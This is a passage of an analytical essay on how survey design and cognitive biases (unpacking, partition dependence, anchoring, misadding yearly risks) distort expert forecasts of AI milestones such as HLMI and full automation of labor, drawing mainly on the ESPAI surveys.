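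Knowing a subject does not reliably prevent these errors. Philip Tetlock reports in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that political experts inflated their probabilities when he had them consider increasingly detailed scenarios about the future of countries such as Canada. The experts most willing to entertain several points of view, whom he calls foxes, were the most susceptible. Their openness, which usually helps forecasters, made each new scenario more likely to seem plausible to them.

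### When unpacking lowers the answer

Adding detail can lower a judged probability instead of raising it. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that naming typical examples of a category had no noticeable effect on its judged probability, whereas naming unusual ones lowered it. Their explanation is that people judge a category by its typical members, but a list of unusual examples turns their attention to weak cases, and they forget to add back the strong ones.

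This makes it harder to predict how AI forecasts will behave. If most experts consider brain simulation far-fetched, they might give a lower probability for AGI "through larger versions of today's models, through the scanning and simulation of a human brain, or in any other way" than for AGI alone. Splitting the period before a deadline into windows could also lower the probability given by an expert who thinks the first window is absurdly early.

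The rule that two complementary answers add up to 100% also has exceptions. Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz (1999) asked people about pairs of possibilities they knew little about, such as whether petrol or alcohol has the higher freezing point. The average answers to the opposite questions added up to less than 100%. Respondents who lack evidence for either possibility may give a low probability to whichever one they are asked about. Few AI researchers have good evidence about the 2060s, so their answers about that decade could be too low for the same reason.

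Unpacking therefore does affect judgement, but the direction and size of the effect may differ between subjects. The physicians' result is the most relevant to time windows, but it comes from 52 people's judgements about one patient.

### The drift towards equal shares

Someone who knows nothing about ten candidates for a job may give each a 10% chance. But if he divides the possibilities into "this candidate gets the job" and "this candidate doesn't", equal shares give the candidate a 50% chance. *Partition dependence* is the tendency of answers to move towards equal shares for whatever categories the question offers or suggests.

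A simplified model shows what this could do to a deadline forecast. Suppose that an expert's answer is 70% her own belief and 30% equal shares:

answer = 0.7 × belief + 0.3 × equal share

An expert believes there is a 10% chance that a machine electrician will exist by the end of 2030. Her answer depends on how the survey divides the time before and after that date.

| Categories in the question | Equal share for the years up to 2030 | Her answer for the years up to 2030 |
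|---|---|---|
| Up to 2030; later or never | 1/2 | 7% + 15% = 22% |
| Up to 2030; four categories for later or never | 1/5 | 7% + 6% = 13% |
| Four windows up to 2030; later or never | 4/5 | 7% + 24% = 31% |

The same belief produces answers ranging from 13% to 31%, all of them coherent. In the last row, the expert splits the 31% across four short windows, so no single number has to look high.

The weights of 70% and 30% are only an illustration, but researchers have published models of this form. Robert Clemen and Canan Ulu, in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008), combine a person's support for an event with a term for the prior belief that all the events are equally likely. Other researchers multiply odds instead. With the same weights, this gives 18%, 12% and 25% for the three rows. The order is the same as in the table but the range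 is narrower, so the table's numbers are only rough.

The drift most distorts forecasts that are far from equal shares. The expert who gives 20%, 25%, 25% and 30% to four categories would barely change her answer, because equal shares would be 25% each. The sceptic who believes 1%, 1%, 3% and 95% would answer about 8%, 8%, 10% and 74%. His stated probability of a machine electrician by 2045 would rise from 5% to 26%, so a reader of the survey would mistake him for a moderate.

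### Evidence for equal shares

In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) showed that wording alone can suggest the categories. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, which suggests two possibilities: Sunday is hotter or it isn't. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Both questions describe the same event, but the first wording produced higher answers.

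Their groups were small, some with only about 20 people. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans recruited online. The table gives the median answers from their replication.

| Question | Wording that suggests two possibilities | Wording that suggests more | Equal share under the second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
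| Weather: one day of seven | 23.75% | 15% | 14% |
| Sport | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| Business: one company of thirty | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Weather: five days of seven | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| A job applicant's chance, after reading part of a reference | 70% | 50% | 10% |

In all five rows, the medians differ in the predicted direction. In the fourth row, equal shares would give a higher answer under the second wording, and people's answers were higher. The differences were clear for the two weather questions and the job question. For sport, only one of the two statistical tests found a difference, and for business neither did.

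The job question is the most relevant to expert surveys, because respondents had some evidence to judge by. Their answers were far from 10% under either wording, so they used the reference, but the wording still moved the median by 20 percentage points.

Another of the original studies had people choose between two rewards, one of which depended on an uncertain event. In 2003, 23% chose the uncertain reward under the two-possibility wording and 11% under the other. Ding and Feldman found 21% and 24%, so the effect disappeared. They didn't offer to pay randomly chosen participants according to their choices, as the original study had, so people may have chosen less carefully. Still, the replication supports partition dependence in stated probabilities much better than in decisions, and its effects were mostly weaker than the original ones.

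Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) studied cases closer to a points question, in which people assign probabilities to categories an analyst has listed. People who knew more about the subject drifted less towards equal shares, but specialists in decision analysis were still susceptible. Knowledge helps less with AI milestones, because a researcher who knows the field well may have only a vague opinion about whether a machine electrician is more likely to arrive in 2038 or 2048.

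### Equal shares in questions about deadlines

Each fixed-years question suggests two possibilities, that the milestone will or won't have arrived by the date, even though it doesn't list windows. In the 70/30 model, every answer therefore moves towards 50%. The expert who believes the probabilities are 20% by 2030, 45% by 2035 and 70% by 2045 would answer 29%, 46.5% and 64%.

Subtraction then gives her 17.5% for each of the two middle windows, down from 25%. The equal-share part adds the same 15 points to every answer, so subtracting one answer from another cancels it and leaves only 70% of the probability she believes. The lost probability goes to the two ends, with the years up to 2030 getting 29% instead of 20% and the remainder getting 36% instead of 30%. The fixed-years format can therefore make an expert appear to expect a machine electrician both sooner and later than she does.

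Online surveys may add another distortion, *carryover*, in which someone bases an answer partly on the previous ones. For example, an expert who has just typed 20% for 2030 may not move far enough above it when she answers for 2035. Venkat Prava and colleagues modelled an expert's answer as a mixture of her own probability, partition dependence and two anchors from her earlier answers in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys for Continuous Variables* (2016). They applied the model to two sets of answers to estimate the size of each bias.

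### Too little difference between deadlines

Partition dependence and carryover both make forecasts for different deadlines too similar. In an extreme case, the deadline has almost no effect. In a test described in Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Barbara Mellers asked participants in a forecasting tournament whether Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall, with a deadline of either three or six months.

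| | Within three months | Within six months | Implied hazard for the second three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 1 / 60 = 1.7% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 9 / 85 = 10.6% |

The regular forecasters' averages imply a 40% chance that Assad would fall in the first three months but, if he survived them, less than a 2% chance that he would fall in the next three. The likelier explanation is that people answered an easier question, about how unstable the government looked, and gave much the same number whatever the deadline. A less likely explanation is that they expected a decisive battle within weeks.

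The superforecasters did much better. They gave 15% for three months and 24% for six. If the hazard were constant, 15% for three months would imply 28% for six, which is close to their answer. They may have had reasons to expect a lower hazard later, so the small gap isn't necessarily an error.

The regular forecasters' averages don't violate the rules of coherence, because 41% is higher than 40%, so software that only checks for falling probabilities would pass them. It would also pass an expert who gives 40% for a machine electrician by 2030 and 41% by 2035, although she has left only 1 percentage point for five years in which robots are likely to keep improving. The problem is much easier to see in the hazard than in the cumulative probabilities.

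AI researchers give higher probabilities for long periods than for short ones when the periods differ greatly. ESPAI's 2023 wave asked roughly 280 people how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years of it. Grace and colleagues report medians of 10% and 60%. At a constant yearly rate, 10% within two years would imply 79% within 30. The lower median could mean that the researchers allowed too little for the extra 28 years, or that they thought something must be holding AI back if it hadn't pulled far ahead soon after HLMI. The comparison is also weak evidence of how researchers treat deadlines five or ten years apart, which are harder to distinguish.

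### Adding up yearly risks

Some experts build a long forecast from a short one. An engineer might decide that a machine that can do an electrician's job has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it does, then add ten of these chances to get 50% within ten years. The correct answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, because each year's 5% applies only if the machine hasn't already arrived.

| Period at 5% a year | Adding the yearly chances | Correct probability |
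|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | 9.75% |
| 10 years | 50% | 40% |
| 20 years | 100% | 64% |
| 30 years | 150% | 79% |

The shortcut causes little error over two years, but over twenty it makes a probable event appear certain. The engineer would notice that 150% is impossible, but 50% looks reasonable and doesn't conflict with any other cumulative probability he might give.

People who don't calculate often err in the other direction. Harriet Shaklee and Baruch Fischhoff (1990) found that people tended to underestimate how much the risk of pregnancy builds up over years of using the same contraceptive. A couple who hear that a method fails 5% of the time in a year may still think the risk is about 5% after ten years, when it is about 40%. In *Judging Cumulative Risk* (1997), James Doyle found that people use several shortcuts to estimate such risks, so their errors needn't cancel out or all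 go in the same direction. Someone who adds up the yearly risks will overestimate the total, while someone who adjusts the one-year figure upwards may adjust it far too little.

In these studies, participants were given the yearly risk and only had to work out the cumulative risk. An AI expert also has to estimate the yearly risk, and usually has no reason to think it is constant. If she gives 5% for next year and 25% within ten years, she may have accumulated the risk incorrectly, or she may expect progress to slow down. A researcher can tell which only by asking what she expects for the years in between or by watching her do the arithmetic.

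Respondents aren't asked for yearly chances in ESPAI's main timing questions, so they make this mistake only if they choose to reason from yearly chances. A reader who tries to work out a forecast for 2045 from someone else's yearly estimate is more likely to make it.

### Signs of these errors in AI surveys

Misreading is the only one of these errors that researchers have counted directly in forecasts of AI milestones. The evidence for the others comes mainly from medicine, politics, weather and contraception, so their size in forecasts of AI dates can only be inferred. ESPAI's questions about human extinction come closest to a test on AI researchers, though they aren't about arrival dates.

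In 2023, nearly all respondents divided 100% among five long-run effects of HLMI, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for this category was 9%. Each respondent also answered one of three questions about extinction. The most common version, which 1,321 people answered, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean answer was 16.2%.

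Support theory and partition dependence both predict this difference. The first question lists four alternatives, so an equal split gives each outcome 20%, while the second lists none, so an equal split gives 50%. The first question is also conditional on HLMI existing, which should raise the answer if it has any effect. But part of the gap may arise because some respondents didn't count disempowerment without extinction as "extremely bad". The median was 5% for both questions, so a minority with high answers must account for most of the difference in means. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the extinction questions as mostly consistent, and close to those on HLMI's long-run effects, which is a fair summary of the medians.

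A second group of 661 respondents estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome. This is one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so its probability can't exceed that of all the ways together. Yet this group's median was 10% and its mean 19.4%, against 5% and 16.2% for the broader question. Smaller groups in 2022 gave the same two medians, with means of 20.5% for the narrower question and 15.7% for the broader one. The difference in means in 2023 is larger than chance would usually produce between random groups of this size.

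Like the physicians' 164%, this conflict is between the answers of different groups, not within one person's answers. Naming a specific route to disaster apparently made disaster seem more likely, as the unpacking effect predicts.

The third version added a deadline by asking about extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years. Its 655 respondents gave a median of 5%, the same as with no deadline, and a mean of 14.4%. They may have ignored the deadline, as the regular forecasters did with Assad, or they may have expected nearly all of the danger to fall within the century. The second view could be reasonable for someone who fears extinction from AI, since ESPAI's combined forecast in the same wave gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. A 20-year deadline would have been a better test of whether respondents took the deadline into account.

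## Answers that depend on the form of the question

ESPAI's respondents gave much the same chance of extinction with a 100-year deadline as without one, but their dates for HLMI depended heavily on the form of the question. In 2023, half the respondents gave probabilities for set periods (the fixed-years form), and the curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to their answers crossed 50% after 34 years, in about 2057. The other half gave dates for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities form), and their curve crossed 50% after 17 years, in about 2040. Both halves had read the same definition of HLMI.

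The published date of 2047 weights the two halves equally and matches neither. Their dates are 17 years apart, more than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 waves. The question's form doesn't explain that movement, because both waves used both forms. Even respondents in the fixed-years half of 2023 expected HLMI sooner than the combined 2022 forecast, which put it 37 years away.

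### The gap in the raw answers

The gap is just as clear in the answers themselves, without fitted curves, which can exaggerate a difference. In Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, the median answers in the fixed-years half were a 10% chance of HLMI within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. The 10% and 50% points appear in both sets, and each is twice as far away in the fixed-years half.

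Splitting the forecasts into windows shows where they differ. In the table, each set of medians stands for one imaginary person's forecast. The fixed-probabilities column is calculated by assuming a constant yearly rate between the dates that person named.

| Window | Fixed years | Fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 years | 10% | 26% |
| Years 11 to 20 | 20% | 24% |
| Years 21 to 40 | 20% | 33% |
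| Later or never | 50% | 17% |

The two columns are nearly equal for the second decade. They differ most for the first decade and for the remainder, which is three times as large in the fixed-years column. The yearly rates after year 20 also differ widely, at 1.7% for fixed years and 5.2% for fixed probabilities. A government deciding whether to prepare for HLMI within ten years would see a one-in-ten chance in one column and a one-in-four chance in the other.

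The gap also appears for other milestones. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that a retail salesperson's job would be fully automated by 2043, but only about 15% of fixed-probabilities respondents put the 50% date later than that. For FAOL, the two forms can be compared only at the 10% level, because the median fixed-years respondent gave a 10% chance within 50 years, the longest period offered. The fixed-probabilities half put the 10% date 40 years away, so the gap is proportionally smaller.

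### From 2016 to the newest wave

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported this effect in the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, where the form of the question made a difference in all their prediction questions and in their pilot studies. After adjusting for respondents' backgrounds, they estimated that the fixed-probabilities form brought a typical respondent's 50% date for HLMI about 29% closer. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the form had no effect. Where respondents had studied mattered more. Those with North American undergraduate degrees gave waiting times nearly three times as long as those with Asian degrees.

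AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same pattern among AI researchers and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who answered questions while the team was preparing the 2016 survey. It calls the evidence "modest", which was fair for one survey and its pilots.

Three later surveys found a difference in the same direction as the 2016 survey. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019 about a somewhat easier milestone, at which machines outperform the median paid human on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. They report that the fixed-probabilities form shortened timelines by 57%, but the correct figure appears to be about 43%, because their estimate is a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale. They also warn that none of their findings about what predicts timelines would remain statistically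 significant after correction for testing many factors at once. The 2019 result is therefore weak on its own, but Grace and colleagues also found systematically later forecasts from fixed-years questions in both the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys.

It is less clear whether the gap persists in the wave published in September 2026. AI Impacts describes its waves as very similar, which suggests that the newest one also used both forms. But Portfolio reports a single date for each milestone, without separating the forms. If answers to the two forms still differ by a factor of two, they are more than a decade apart for HLMI, which the single date of 2042 does not show.

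*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports an exception for a different kind of milestone, the arrival of AI systems that have experiences of their own. In 2024, AI researchers and members of the public answered either fixed-years or fixed-probabilities questions. After a curve was fitted to each person's answers, the median dates from the two forms showed no significant difference (p = 0.882). This is more surprising because respondents to the fixed-probabilities questions could not answer "never", which should have pushed their dates earlier. The test combined researchers with the public, and the fixed-years questions covered a much longer period, from 2024 itself to 2100. Either of those features, or the subject, might explain the exception. The effect is common in forecasts of AI capabilities but may not occur with every milestone or every set of dates.

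### What the gap says about the experts

The figures of 34 and 17 years come from different people, so they don't show that any individual was incoherent. But because respondents were randomly assigned to one form of the question, the two halves should hold much the same views on average, and if they had swapped forms, their forecasts would have swapped too. Many respondents would therefore have given a noticeably different forecast with the other form. We can't tell from the data whether nearly everyone would have shifted a little or a minority would have shifted a lot.

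Forecasts that change with the form of the question are best described as unstable opinion. An expert who has never considered when machines will be able to do an electrician's job makes up a forecast on the spot, and the form of the question influences it. If she later saw both forms side by side, she might notice the conflict and settle on one answer. Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts makes a similar point in a footnote, saying that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. Part of the wide spread of ESPAI's answers comes from the mixture of forms, so a chart of all the answers makes the field look more divided than it is.

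Grace and colleagues count these effects as evidence against the accuracy of their forecasts. They also cite Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways and got answers that differed by a factor of nearly a million. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of some other rare events for comparison. AI researchers have more quantitative training, and their answers may depend less on the form of the question, but their forecasts of when HLMI will arrive still differed by a factor of two.

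A direct test would ask the same people both forms of the question, some weeks apart so that they could not copy their earlier answers. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues contacted the 2016 respondents again, but their comparison uses 49 people who received the same form both times, so it does not show how much a person's answers would differ between forms. The group's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant in so small a sample.

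### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed several explanations but have not tested them against each other. Zhang and colleagues list the cause as a question for future work. Still, some explanations fit the existing data better than others.

Perhaps the experts are *anchoring*, which means starting from a convenient number and adjusting it too little. In the fixed-probabilities form, experts give a number of years, so they might start from zero and settle on too few years. In the fixed-years form, they give a probability, so they might start from 0%, because the milestone hasn't been reached yet, and settle on too low a probability. Both errors would produce a difference in the direction that the surveys found.

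Small errors of this kind could produce a large gap between answers to the two forms. The expert who gives a machine electrician 20% by 2030, 45% by 2035 and 70% by 2045 has a median date in the middle of 2037. If she goes only four-fifths of the way to her real answer in either form, starting from the end of 2026 for dates and from zero for probabilities, the two forms give different medians. In the fixed-probabilities form, her 50% date becomes the middle of 2035, about eight and a half years away. In the fixed-years form, she answers 16%, 36% and 56%, which puts her 50% date in 2042, more than fifteen years away and nearly twice as far.

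Respondents could also use the numbers in the question as starting points. From a list of 10, 20 and 50 years, they may infer that 50 years is a natural period over which to spread the probability, whereas the fixed-probabilities form includes no dates. Researchers could check this easily by giving some respondents 5, 10 and 20 years and others 20, 50 and 100, then comparing the fitted curves. ESPAI's variation is too small to help, since its list for HLMI stops at 40 years and the others at 50, and the milestones differ as well.

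Reluctance to use the ends of the scale is a weaker explanation because it fits only the late dates. Avoiding very high probabilities would make the fixed-years curve rise too slowly there, as it does. But the same people should also avoid very low probabilities, which would make the fixed-years forecast earlier at the start. The HLMI answers show the opposite, reaching 10% after ten years in the fixed-years form and after five in the other. A drift towards equal shares fails for the same reason, because it would pull low answers up towards 50%. Respondents also seem willing to give extreme answers. In the AI Impacts data, the median chance of FAOL within ten years was 0%, and more than a quarter of respondents gave a 100% chance that a retail salesperson's job would be automatable by 2073.

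Round numbers are common in the data, and all the medians for HLMI are multiples of five. An expert who thinks the 50% date is 17 years away may write 15 or 20, but rounding goes both ways and can't turn 20 years into 40. Rounding could matter more for remote milestones. An expert who gives FAOL a 2% chance within ten years may round it down to zero, and a curve fitted to zeros will rise later than one fitted to her real estimates.

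Part of the gap at high probabilities arises because the fixed-probabilities form has no "never" option. A sceptic who thinks the probability will never reach 90% will probably still give a 90% date when asked for one. This can't explain why the 10% dates differ, because even a strong sceptic can usually give a 10% date.

Respondents who mistake deadlines for windows probably also push the fixed-years results later. The falling answers that Grace and colleagues removed amount to about 6% of the fixed-years answers, if nearly all of them came from that half. Even if everyone who gave them actually put the chance of HLMI within 20 years above the median, restoring them would raise the median from 30% to only about 34%, assuming the answers between the median and the 85th percentile are evenly spread. The fixed-probabilities half gave 50%. Misreadings that weren't removed would add to the effect,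 but there would have to be a great many of them to close the gap.

Anchoring on the present fits the whole pattern best because it would lead experts to give later dates in the fixed-years form at both low and high probabilities. This explanation remains a conjecture until someone tests it by deliberately varying the starting points.

### Which form is more accurate

After the 2016 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues wrote that earlier forecasting research had also found differences between the two forms but gave no clear guidance on which was more accurate, so they averaged them. The later waves did the same. Equal weight is reasonable for a team with no evidence either way, but it guarantees only that the result lies between the two forms. If both forms give dates that are too late, or both give dates that are too early, the average will be wrong in the same direction.

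*Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, by Ali Abbas, David Budescu and colleagues (2008), tested the two methods on other subjects. People judged uncertain quantities with either the probability or the value fixed. Fixing the value, which is equivalent to naming the year, was slightly but consistently better. It produced fewer answers in an impossible order and more accurate estimates, it took a little less time, and most participants preferred it. This mildly supports fixed-years questions, but the participants chose between bets, with a spinning wheel to represent the probability, whereas ESPAI's respondents type three numbers into boxes. Much of the trouble with ESPAI's fixed-years form comes from people who misunderstand those boxes.

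The best test would be to score real AI forecasts as the milestones are reached or missed. Zhang and colleagues made a start with the 2016 survey. By their count, its forecasts implied that about four of the milestones would be reached by the start of 2022, with a range of one to seven. Two were reached, which suggests the forecasts were slightly too early, though the difference is well within chance. But both of those milestones were reached before the dates to which respondents had given a 50% chance. A program won at poker in July 2019, when the forecast was mid-2021, and one outperformed people at Atari games in March 2020, when the forecast was late 2033. These forecasts combine both forms of the question, so we can't tell from the results which form produced better forecasts.

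An informal attempt in 2023 to score the milestones by question form could use the fixed-probabilities answers, since each gave a date that had either passed or not. The fixed-years answers were harder to score because the shortest deadline, ten years, would not expire until 2026. One proposal was to assume a constant risk of arrival and calculate what each ten-year probability implied for seven years. Under that assumption, a 30% chance within ten years implies a 22% chance within seven. But if an expert who gave 30% expected most of the progress near the end of the decade, her actual seven-year figure might be 10%, and the score would be based on a forecast she never made. The person who suggested the method conceded that constant risk was not very realistic here.

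The same discussion raised doubts about whether the gap exists over periods as short as ten years. In a quick comparison of ten milestones from the 2016 survey, the fixed-years form gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two. This is weak evidence for a gap, since at least five of the seven differences would be in the expected direction about 23% of the time if both directions were equally likely. It is also weak evidence against one, because only 24 to 52 people considered each milestone, and they were divided between the two forms. The 2023 answers about HLMI come from a far larger group and show a clear gap at ten years and earlier.

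Respondents to the 2016 survey answered in May and June, so their ten-year deadlines had passed by the end of June 2026. Researchers can now score those answers without assuming a constant risk. They still have to judge whether a milestone had become "feasible", which is harder than checking whether somebody had announced it.

Even if one form of the question scored clearly better, it might not be the better method, because all the milestones depend on the pace of AI research in the same ten years. If progress was faster than most researchers expected, the form that produces earlier dates will score better on nearly every milestone, and if it was slower, the other form will. Dozens of milestones might therefore amount to little more than one test. The form that scored better could be just as biased as the other, but in the direction that matched the pace of progress. Scoring both forms on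 forecasts from several fields and periods would show whether one is more accurate in general.

### All tasks and all occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger. In 2023, the combined forecasts put the 50% date for HLMI at 2047 and for FAOL at 2116, 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, and 56 in the newest wave. According to Portfolio, that wave's authors still can't explain why the gap is so large.

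The raw medians that AI Impacts published for 2023 show the same contrast within each form:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

Asking experts for the probability of HLMI by a fixed year, instead of the year by which it reaches a fixed probability, lowers the chance they give it within 20 years from 50% to 30%. Asking about occupations instead of tasks lowers that chance from 30% to 2%.

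These answers look impossible to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, or is itself one large task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then every occupation can be automated. HLMI would therefore imply FAOL, and FAOL would have to be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date. Yet the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while FAOL had reached only 20% by 2051 in the reanalysis. Any coherent combination would have to raise the FAOL forecast by at least 30 points, lower the HLMI forecast by as much, or move both.

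Grace and colleagues find the argument plausible but not conclusive, and call the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable". A respondent may think of a task as narrow, with a clear end, such as fitting a socket. An electrician also has to notice when a customer's plan is unsafe, talk her out of it and take responsibility for the result. A respondent who doesn't count these as tasks could consistently expect HLMI well before FAOL, although the survey's wording, "every task", gives little support for that reading.

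They also suggest that people may include physical work when they think of occupations but forget it when they think of tasks. This explanation fits poorly with the survey's other results. Respondents in the same wave gave AI a 50% chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years, sooner than the 24 years for HLMI. Researchers who thought robots would lack the physical skill for many jobs until the next century would be unlikely to expect a machine to wire a house by 2040.

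The survey team suspects that some respondents forecast the adoption of "full automation of labor" (FAOL) rather than its feasibility. Both the name and the wording of the question fit this suspicion. AI Impacts (2022) defined FAOL by what machines "could be built" to do, but then asked how likely it was that full automation "will happen" within 10, 20 or 50 years. A hurried reader could easily think the question was about jobs disappearing.

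Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume undisturbed science, so the possibility of a catastrophe that stopped research would lower forecasts for FAOL but not for HLMI. This could explain a gap this large only if respondents thought such a catastrophe very likely. Suppose FAOL had the same 50% chance as HLMI by 2047 if science went undisturbed, and no chance otherwise. Respondents would then have to put the probability of a disruption above 60% to bring the overall chance below 20%. It is more likely that few of them thought about the missing condition.

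The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Just before the FAOL question, respondents had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and in the sciences (77). Respondents then had to estimate when all occupations would be automated, which can't be earlier than the date for the one they had just named. The HLMI questions contained no such exercise. Research on unpacking suggests that naming difficult examples can lower the probability people give to a whole category.

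Results from 2016 support this. Grace and colleagues report that respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years but the automation of AI researchers' jobs in 109. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and about 124 years. HLMI covers every task that AI researchers do, so these forecasts contradict each other even for a single occupation, and the name "full automation of labor" can't be the only cause. Asking about a concrete, demanding job seems to produce later dates than asking about "every task", perhaps because the general phrase doesn't make respondents think of the demanding cases.

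A smaller conflict of the same kind appeared among the tasks in 2023. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. That was three years later than their forecast for machines outperforming people at every task. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because human workers had failed to solve most of these problems, and machines might outperform people at everything people can do without solving them.

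A third method in the same survey suggests that the HLMI date is closer than the FAOL date to what researchers believe. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gives a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But progress may not continue at a steady rate, and reaching human level in the average research area is easier than reaching it in all of them. The FAOL date relies more on extrapolation than the HLMI date, because its fixed-years questions stop at 50 years, when the median answer was still only 10%.

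### One headline or two

In his reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski argues that the survey should combine HLMI and FAOL in its headline result. He regards them as two ways of asking one question, and he doubts that publishing them separately encourages nuance. He says readers will remember only one number, and separate results let them choose the one they like. Of the 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 preprint, six gave a date for HLMI alone, one gave dates for both, and 13 gave neither. Similarly, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives 2047 as the survey's estimate and mentions "full automation" only as an example of the limits of surveys.

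Adamczewski argues that opponents of merging the results for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are inconsistent. Previous reports kept HLMI and FAOL separate but combined the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. Anyone who objects in principle to averaging over different wordings, he reasons, should object to that too. He would keep the separate results available for readers who want them, and he says he is moderately confident that merging is an improvement.

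The comparison between the two kinds of merging is not quite fair. The two question forms ask for points on the same curve for a given milestone, so their answers should agree however the questions are read. HLMI and FAOL, however, may be different events to respondents. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put the two milestones to different participants, so nobody had to decide whether they were the same. If respondents had different events in mind, the merged date of 2073 is a forecast of neither. If the events are the same, the two sets of answers contradict each other, and merging them hides the contradiction without showing which answer was mistaken.

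His evidence about citations shows a real problem, but it has a simpler remedy. The survey could publish the two dates in one sentence, so that no one can quote 2047 without seeing 2116, and give the range between the two question forms beside each. The headline would be clumsier than a single year, but a minister would learn from it that a change of wording can lead the same experts to favour 2040, 2057 or the next century. That matters more to her plans than the exact position of the average. At little cost, the next wave could also ask a few hundred respondents about both milestones, show them any conflict between their answers, and invite them to explain it or change their minds.

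## Fitting curves and combining experts

Grace and colleagues calculated the published ESPAI dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL by fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers and then averaging the curves. Both steps involve choices that can change the probability assigned to a time interval, even if every respondent's answers are coherent.

### What three answers leave open

Suppose an expert gives a machine electrician a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years and a 30% chance within 20. Her answers imply a 20% chance that it arrives in the second decade, but they don't show how that chance is spread across the decade. The chance that it arrives in year 13 or 14 could be anything from 0% to 20%. She might put none of the 20% before year 15, or she might have in mind a particular robot due in year 13.

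A published figure for those two years therefore depends on the curve a researcher draws between her answers. A straight line gives 4 percentage points, and a constant yearly rate gives 4.2. The two results are close only because both methods assume that she spread the probability smoothly over the decade, which she never said.

Her answers do limit how much probability a window can contain. The most it can contain is the rise in her cumulative probability from the last date she answered for before the window opens to the first one after it closes. For years 6 to 15, that is the rise from 0% today to 30% in year 20, so the window may contain anything from 0 to 30 percentage points. Such limits are often too wide for planning, but researchers could report them beside the estimate to show how much of it comes from the curve.

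ESPAI has to fit some curves because half of its respondents give probabilities and the other half give dates, and averaging the two requires turning each answer into a complete forecast. Curves also help in comparing waves, since "within ten years" covers different calendar years in each. But Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts notes that the raw answers may be better for a reader interested in only one form of one question.

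Grace and colleagues' best-known short-term figure, a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, depends partly on the fitted curves. The half of respondents who were asked about fixed years gave no probability for any date before 2033, so their contribution to the 2027 figure comes entirely from the part of each curve before the first answer.

### The gamma curve

ESPAI's analysts use the *gamma distribution*, a family of smooth curves with two adjustable numbers. The probability density at t years from the survey is

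f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

The scale, θ, stretches or shrinks the time axis, and the denominator makes the total probability 100%. The shape, k, controls how the hazard changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is above 1, the hazard starts at zero and rises towards a ceiling, and if k is below 1, it starts high and falls towards a floor. The hazard can't both fall and rise on the same curve, so no gamma curve fits the forecast of an expert who sees a good chance in the next five years, little chance for a while after that, and another good chance in the 2040s.

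A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two of an expert's answers, but usually not three. Suppose an expert gives 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Only one gamma curve passes through both points, and it reaches 90% after about 53 years. If she gives 50 years for a 90% chance, which was the median for HLMI in 2023, the curve fits well. But she may answer 150 years because she thinks the milestone will take a century or more if today's methods fail. The curve through her first two answers gives a 99.95% chance by then, instead of 90%.

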